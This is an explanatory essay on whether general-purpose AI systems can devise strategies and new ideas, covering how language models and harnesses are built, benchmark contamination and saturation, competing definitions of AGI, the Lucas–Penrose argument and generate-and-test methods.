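# Could a general-purpose AI devise strategies and new ideas, and how would we measure it?

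## The question and the terms needed to judge it

A general-purpose AI is a single system that people use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples, and each can draft a contract, repair a program and discuss a proof. Most earlier AI programs did only one job. General systems now produce work that looks like planning and invention, but researchers disagree about whether it really is. The dispute is about abstraction, strategy and new ideas. Abstraction means representing a situation by the features and rules that carry over to other situations. Strategy means choosing goals and a policy for reaching them when facts are missing and other parties may respond. A new idea is one that nobody has had before.

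The question of whether a general-purpose AI could devise strategies and new ideas involves three separate claims, and people often defend one with evidence for another. The possibility claim is that some machine, perhaps one that nobody has built, could plan and invent. The present-ability claim is that the systems of 2026 do so. The imminence claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, is near.

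If a model solves every problem on a mathematical olympiad paper, and none of them appeared in its training data, that is good evidence that it can currently do one kind of task. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) points out that competitions have a fixed syllabus, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on. A research problem may have no solution, or none that existing methods can reach, and it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything. A perfect score is therefore not enough to establish that the model could do research, let alone conduct a negotiation, or to predict when a machine could do both.

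If the model fails every problem, the possibility claim could still be true, because one model's failure in one year doesn't establish a limit on all machines. Arguments for possibility, in turn, don't show what present systems can do. If the brain is a physical system and another physical system could do its work, that was as true in 1950, when no computer could do any of this. But if a present system demonstrates an ability, that proves the ability is possible for a machine. The imminence claim requires a rate of progress and a reason to expect that rate to hold for the abilities still missing, and neither of the other claims can supply these.

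### How developers build a general-purpose system

The core of a system like ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu writes the model as a function $p_\theta$ that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce a paragraph, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

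The function is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a network builds up features that no programmer wrote. In a network for images, the early layers learn to detect edges and the deeper layers combine edges into faces. Only tests on unfamiliar situations can show whether the features inside a language model amount to abstraction in the sense above.

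Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that its predictions improve. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). This is the usual explanation of why training on one task yields a system with many uses.

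The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a verifier, which is anything that checks a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, a set of program tests or a stored solution. The model produces attempts at a problem, the verifier marks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a correct method, so this kind of training can in principle reinforce methods that appear nowhere in the training text. But it works only where a verifier exists. Verifiers are good for proofs but poor for business plans, which is a reason not to assume that a model skilled at proofs is also skilled at business plans.

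Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube" and forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model compared pencils, coffee beans and candles with the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power when the model answers, and allowing more of it often improves the answers. The same trained model can therefore get quite different scores, which are hard to interpret unless the tester reports how much computing power was allowed.

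On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To open a file or run an experiment, it needs surrounding software called a harness. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as for a literature search, the harness runs the search, appends the results to the text, and has the model continue. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) argues that an effective harness needs a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some management of the text that reaches the model, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A model working inside such a harness is usually called an agent.

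Memory comes from the harness as well. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a Claude model has no access to earlier turns of a conversation unless the harness sends them again. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed that limit. The model can summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, but each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a September 2026 model, describes an alternative in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows. With either method, a model can follow a plan for days only if the harness keeps the plan as text.

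This division of labour makes it harder to judge whether a model can devise strategies. Liu describes Rethlas, a theorem-proving harness with written instructions distilled from mathematicians' habits: build a toy example, look for a counterexample, and when several plans fail, work out which obstacle they share. If a model inside Rethlas starts with a simple case, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the instructions. Removing the harness does not always solve this problem, because developers now post-train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) concludes that the harness is part of the agent's effective behaviour. A test result therefore measures the combination of model and harness. However, stronger models tend to need less help of this kind, and developers have been able to drop instructions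 that weaker models required.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, for example, poses undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law and counts the correct answers. A high score is direct evidence only of how well a system answers those questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that inferring broader ability from it often fails, because systems tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, where tasks are messier.

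Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI worried that a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities might be contaminated, so it built another from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it. Contamination makes claims of originality especially hard to judge, because a model can produce the same text whether it remembered a solution or devised it.

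The standard defence is a held-out set, which consists of test tasks that the tester keeps from developers so that nobody can train models on them. For instance, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics asks models to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus's protein shell will assemble correctly. Each model submits its predictions once.

Saturation is the point at which top scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems, as happened with the programming test HumanEval. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the idea into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and compare the gap with the error to be expected from a test of limited size:

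$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index S approaches 1 as the gap between the top models' scores becomes too small to distinguish from noise. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 93%, S is about 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation.

That label depends heavily on how many questions are counted when computing the error. Akhtar and colleagues use only the square root of a test's real number of questions, so that 400 count as 20, to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. If all 400 are counted, the same scores give an S of about 0.24, in the "low" class. In their own check on 60 benchmarks, using the full count hardly changed the order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one in five benchmarks kept the same label. Their ranking of benchmarks is thus much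 more robust than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

Scores can also bunch together far below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new generation of models may end it. Models can also pass the human score without saturating a benchmark, because their scores may still differ clearly from one another. Keeping the questions secret seems to do little to delay saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private tests, which is too few to be sure.

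A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Without these details, "human level" could mean passers-by or specialists, with five minutes or a week. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks testers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Dyno's baseline for an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, comes from 57 people at the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours. In one variant of the task, Anthropic gave its models eight earlier attempts with their scores, and much more time. It then dropped the comparison with people, who had received no such help.

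### Where the term AGI came from

The claim that artificial general intelligence is imminent depends on a term that began as a protest against narrow AI research. By the 1990s, AI had progressed mainly through programs for particular jobs, such as playing chess, and the field was in one of its periodic slumps. A small group of researchers still wanted to build machines with broad intelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that if you talked about real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* likewise traces the term's popularity to computer scientists frustrated with a narrowing field.

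Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the name came out of a search for a book title. He considered the working title, "Real AI", too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about the phrase but liked the other suggestions less. He says the book appeared in 2005, while IBM gives the date as 2007. Some years afterwards, Goertzel learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997.

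In that circle, "general" meant broad, as opposed to "narrow". Goertzel and his colleagues expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but they regarded that level as an arbitrary point on the way. People have since confused breadth with level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Musser distinguishes breadth from level by noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By some older definitions, Musser writes, AGI arrived several years ago, and by others AI still lacks essential faculties. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, whether it was right depended first on which definition it meant.

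## What makes a system general

Researchers have proposed definitions of general intelligence based on success across many environments, speed of learning, or the share of human mental abilities a system has. The same system can therefore be general under one definition and narrow under another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do.

### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, developed the most ambitious definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions and distilled them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they treat an agent as anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward,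 and the rewards in one environment can add up to at most 1. An agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

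There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose that only two environments existed: a game that rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", whose shortest description takes 3 bits, and chess, whose shortest description takes 10. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess program that earns the full reward at chess and nothing in the alternation game scores 1/1,024. A simple learner that earns half the reward in the alternation game and nothing at chess scores 1/16, or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess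 computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward.

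The choice of weights is a deeper problem. The weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. A different language can change which of two agents ranks higher, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects using simplicity to set the weights. A trade negotiation takes a very long program to describe, so success at one would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter could not say how well a human would do on their measure.

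### Learning efficiency, levels and economic value

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019. He objected that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). The measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones.

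Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, unless its developer had already built a good strategy into it. The ARC-AGI puzzles apply this definition. The main difficulty with the definition is accounting for what a system already knows, especially when it has trained on much of the internet.

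"Levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can perform. It has five levels of performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and autonomy has a separate scale (described in Aguilera Briones, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. They thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and that no public system had reached it.

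OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues also quote, defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition focuses on a consequence that many people care about. But as Aguilera Briones points out, a system can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's thinking. A system could also match human thinking at tasks nobody pays for, which the definition doesn't count.

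### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as an AGI.

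| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
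| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape with its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system could score a total of 100 without ever having outwitted an opponent or had an idea that was new to the world. Planning is worth only one point, which GPT-5 earned. The sample task is to fit three cities into a 14-day trip using the available direct flights, with all the facts provided and no opponent. Induction, or finding the rule behind some examples, is worth four points, and GPT-5 earned two. Producing ideas is tested mainly as fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil.

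Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models in August 2026. OpenAI has since released much stronger systems, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the 57% score describes AI in 2025.

Adding up the points allows strengths to compensate for weaknesses. Take a system with nine abilities at 100% and one at zero:

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90\%, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0\%$$

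Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, a comparison that fits the geometric mean better than the sum they use.

But the geometric mean changes sharply when one score is near zero. If the missing ability rises from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, and a single point for memory storage would raise it to 49%, while its total would rise only from 57 to 58.

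The average is a reasonable measure of how much of the human range a system covers. But if "general" means that a system could take on any mental task that an educated adult can, it must have no large gaps in its abilities, and a high average doesn't rule them out. A minimum standard for every ability fits this meaning better. Setting that minimum requires knowing how people score.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

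*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's scheme for making that comparison. The scheme has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Executive functions include planning and the ability to switch approach. The remaining two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

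The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret from developers, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the tasks and results.
2. They give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large group of adults who represent the population and have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

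The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would meet a standard that few people meet. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still likely to be well below half.

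Burnell and colleagues do not include creativity among their ten faculties. They think it may be too hard to isolate, because judgements of quality are subjective, especially when an output has entirely new features. Instead, they test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing varied ideas.

The paper illustrates the profiles with three imaginary systems and gives no scores for real ones. Good tests did not yet exist for much of the scheme. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Executive functions include planning, so some of the faculties that matter most for strategy were among those with the poorest tests.

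### Hard cases

A pocket calculator is narrow by every definition. It could score at most three of the 100 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, for arithmetic and quick sums, and probably fewer because the arithmetic tests include word problems. On Chollet's definition it has no intelligence, because it never learns.

A chess engine has real strategic skill, since it chooses moves against an opponent, but that skill does not carry over to other games. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

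Early language models were broad but weak, and the levels scheme classes such systems as "Emerging AGI". Their breadth counts for less under Chollet's definition, because so much of it came from an enormous amount of training text.

The definitions differ most on models that use specialist tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because testers often cannot separate the parts and people will use the whole. They compare the tools to the specialised modules of a brain. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many such aids as "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover a weakness, such as a very long context window in place of lasting memory or a search engine in place of reliable recall. GPT-6 Astra keeps notes that it can search later, which might count as memory under Google DeepMind's scheme but as a workaround under that of Hendrycks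 and colleagues.

Each position suits a different purpose. A company that wants a plan carried out cares about the whole system, but a tester who wants to measure a particular ability must make sure that a tool isn't supplying it. If a model sends a chess position to an engine and repeats the answer, the result is evidence that it can recognize when to use an engine, but not that it can devise chess strategy itself.

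A woman might lose all language after a stroke but still run her workshop, play chess and learn new games by watching. She would lose all ten points for reading and writing, and many more because the other questions are also in words. Under any rule that requires a minimum in every ability, she would not count as generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter's agents need no language, because they learn how well they are doing from rewards, and under Chollet's definition she would get credit for the games. Her case counts against treating a complete set of human abilities as necessary for generality, though such a set may still be a sensible target for engineers.

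### The objection that no intelligence is general

Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, which state that no single method of learning or optimisation works best on every problem. For example, a program might see 0, 1, 0, 1 and have to predict the next digit. If every possible sequence is equally likely, half of them continue with 0 and half with 1, so a program that follows the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that predicts the opposite. Learning helps only if some sequences are more likely than others.

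Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a specialist with the same energy will do better at its own task.

LeCun had made a similar case on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered him on X. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play far worse than machines because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time,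 memory and data. He thought that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered in a paper two months later that people never have unlimited time and memory. So even if the brain could in theory compute anything, in practice it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side's standard helps us compare real systems. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because even an ordinary laptop can compute anything computable if it has unlimited time and memory. But a laptop can't find the right program for a new problem by itself. LeCun's standard is too strict, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs them solved. The no-free-lunch theorems assume that every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter's weighting avoids that assumption, as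 does considering only problems that arise in the real world.

A system can therefore be general without being the best at everything. It needs to be able to learn to solve a wide range of problems that have some structure, with realistic amounts of time and data. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people do this, and object mainly to the word "general", which they think steers researchers towards copying humans. They propose a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people fail. Researchers would then have to agree on which tasks are important instead of what counts as general. Their proposal gives no reason to think that a machine could not plan or invent.

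### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test can be reliable and still measure different things in a person and a machine. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks is to supply the letter missing from "do_r". A literate adult who failed it might have a reading disorder, whereas GPT-4 earned no credit for letters partly because it received text as tokens and had trouble with the letters inside them.

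Human tests also rely on a pattern that may not hold for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single factor, g, for general intelligence. In psychology, "general" therefore refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. This correlation lets a short test predict how a person will do at many things not on it. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage would be an extraordinary combination in a person.

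Krakauer looked for a similar factor in language models and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies. Scores would rise together even without a shared general ability, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, models learn from overlapping text, and developers try to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac had earlier analyzed 591 models and also found a strong common factor, but they concluded that "achievement" was a better name for it than "intelligence".

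The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence at most. If the factor is weakening, a high score in one area has become a less reliable predictor of scores in others.

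There is some direct evidence that questionnaires designed for humans can mislead when given to models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that ranking models by their questionnaire scores did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes, so the finding does not show that reasoning tests fail in the same way, but it does show that researchers need to check each test against what models actually do.

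### Judging the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for comparing definitions, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI. It is meant for deciding publicly whether a system counts as AGI, for example when a law or contract depends on the answer. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- It provides a test that a system could fail.
- It requires breadth, over areas fixed in advance or on tasks that the system was not prepared for.
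- It makes clear whether the system must act autonomously.
- It says exactly whom or what to compare the system with.
- Its results stay comparable over time, even after revisions.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not score this audit, because an author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition.

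The definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues rate best, each with three high ratings and two partial ones. The levels scheme rates high on breadth and autonomy, and the economic definition rates partial on all five criteria. The loosest definition, that a system is AGI if it beats people at many mental tasks, rates low on four of the five, because whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people.

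Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the loosest definition supports this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does not, because it requires the adult's whole range of abilities, including memory. A defender could reply that this is too strict for a system that already does most of what educated adults do at work. Aguilera Briones considers this a serious argument for a looser definition, but thinks supporters of that definition should make the argument openly.

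The framework helps expose such choices, but its ratings are preliminary. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and other raters might disagree. The ratings also depend on the purpose, so a forecaster or a regulator who wants early warning could reasonably weigh the criteria differently. The evidence about AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict on the claim may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

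## The argument that a machine could plan and invent

Definitions of general intelligence don't settle whether a machine could plan or invent at all. The argument that one could has five premises:

1. People form strategies and ideas by physical processes.
2. A computer can compute whatever matters in those processes.
3. Generating candidates, testing them and keeping the good ones is enough for planning and invention.
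4. Trained models can propose and judge candidates in many fields.
5. A feasible amount of training is enough to produce such models.

Premises 1 and 2 form a scientific argument. If both are true, some computer program could do what a strategist or an inventor does, though perhaps nobody will ever find it. Premises 3 to 5 form an engineering argument that people can build such a machine with existing methods. The engineering argument could succeed even if the scientific one failed and no computer could reproduce human thought, because a machine might devise good plans by a method unlike any person's.

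### People plan and invent by physical processes

Physical changes to the brain affect how people think. A stroke can leave someone unable to plan a meal, and alcohol makes people misjudge risks.

This evidence counts against the view that a non-physical mind makes our decisions and needs the brain only as a broadcast needs a radio. A faulty radio distorts the sound of a play without changing its plot, but alcohol changes the decisions themselves. Nor has anyone found a non-physical influence on brain cells.

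Some people who think AGI is impossible accept this premise. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their earlier claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, but they call their position a version of strict materialism and dispute the later premises instead.

### A computer can compute what matters in those processes

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any procedure a person could complete by following fixed rules. Long division is one such procedure, but a brain may not work by following rules. The physicist David Deutsch later proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch specified a quantum computer. If the principle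 is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that nobody could use it. Simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as those of the surroundings, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody can measure all that. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain.

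The premise covers only what matters for planning and invention, which may be much less than every particle of a brain. The objection would be strong if the machine had to copy them all. Sorting a list, an example used in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), is a helpful comparison. There are many methods of sorting, and a brain, a computer, a set of water pipes or a group of people can carry them out. A computer can therefore sort a clerk's files without simulating the clerk's molecules.

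Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligence depends on all the parts of an organism working together. They point out that even partial malfunctions, such as those in psychiatric illness, do serious harm. This is good evidence that a brain needs most of its parts, but a machine with a different design might not need the same ones.

#### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The best-known objection to this premise comes from mathematical logic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the reasoning and the long dispute that followed. It goes roughly like this:

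1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system S, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system with enough arithmetic in it, a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S".
3. If S is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then G has no proof in S. G is therefore true, and the machine can't produce it.
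4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, so the person is not that machine.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't get around Lucas's argument, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and Lucas can repeat the argument with that sentence.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that S is consistent. The person has shown only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that S is consistent. But if S describes the person's own reasoning, Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of this within S. Lucas replied that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. However, someone can correct every contradiction they notice and still hold one they haven't noticed.

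Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the system behind human reasoning might be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. People would then be machines that couldn't understand their own program. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help work out the sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but F′ can't prove it, although F′ is supposed to describe me. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human reasoning.

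David Chalmers thought the most vulnerable step was the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and argued that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. The history of mathematics also casts doubt on it. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose distinguished such correctable errors from truths that mathematicians regard as unassailable, but Drew McDermott, another critic, found the distinction too vague.

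Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. His theorem doesn't show which of these is true.

Even if the argument were sound, it would do little to show that a machine could not plan or invent. Lucas claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine at recognising the truth of that machine's Gödel sentence. A general or an engineer never has to do this. To rule out machine planning and invention, a critic would have to show that they depend on the same ability, and the argument gives no reason to think so.

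### Generating candidates and testing them is enough

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces many variations on an idea without knowing which will work, then keeps the ones that do. Evolution works similarly, and it produced wings and eyes without foresight.

Engineers call the corresponding method generate-and-test. Suppose a system has to find the rule behind a puzzle in which a few example grids of coloured squares each turn into another grid. The steps are:

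1. A generator, such as a language model, writes many short programs that might express the rule.
2. A verifier runs each program on the example grids and compares the results with the correct ones.
3. The system keeps the programs that came closest, with a note of where they went wrong.
4. The generator uses these to write a new batch.
5. The cycle stops when a program gets every example right or the computing budget runs out.

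The system then runs the winning program on a new grid, without anyone having told it the rule. The programmer has to specify a test but not the solution, which is one answer to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Planning works the same way, with courses of action as the candidates. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and replies.

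Steps 3 and 4 separate this method from plain guessing. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the cycle a refinement loop and regard it as the main advance of the 2025 competition on such puzzles. In one entry, the language model wrote candidate rules in English. Another entry used Python and built up a library of useful pieces of code as it went.

A loop can improve something other than a program. In test-time training, the system adjusts a neural network's weights using the current puzzle's examples. One network with only 7 million weights revises its answer up to 16 times, and it solved 45% of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set. A chain of thought can also serve as a loop if the model proposes a rule, detects a conflict with an example, and tries another rule. For one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while its Deep Think version used 138,000.

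Developers can also add a loop outside the model. A harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54% without changing the model. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

#### Whether invention really works this way

Psychologists still disagree about Campbell's theory, partly because both sides have failed to define "creativity" and "blindness", according to Simonton (2013) in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. He describes each idea by how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about its usefulness. A dish made from a trusted recipe is hardly creative because the cook already knows it will work, whereas a cook who tries an untested combination is working blind to some degree.

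Inventors don't try things at random. They have hunches, which are often good. *The Principle of Blind Variation* responds to this objection by arguing, following Campbell, that such foresight comes from earlier trial and error, which the inventor remembers. A language model's hunches likewise come from the trial and error of its training.

Gabora (2013) raises a more serious difficulty, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so he was never choosing among them by a single standard. In the puzzle example, by contrast, the test stays the same.

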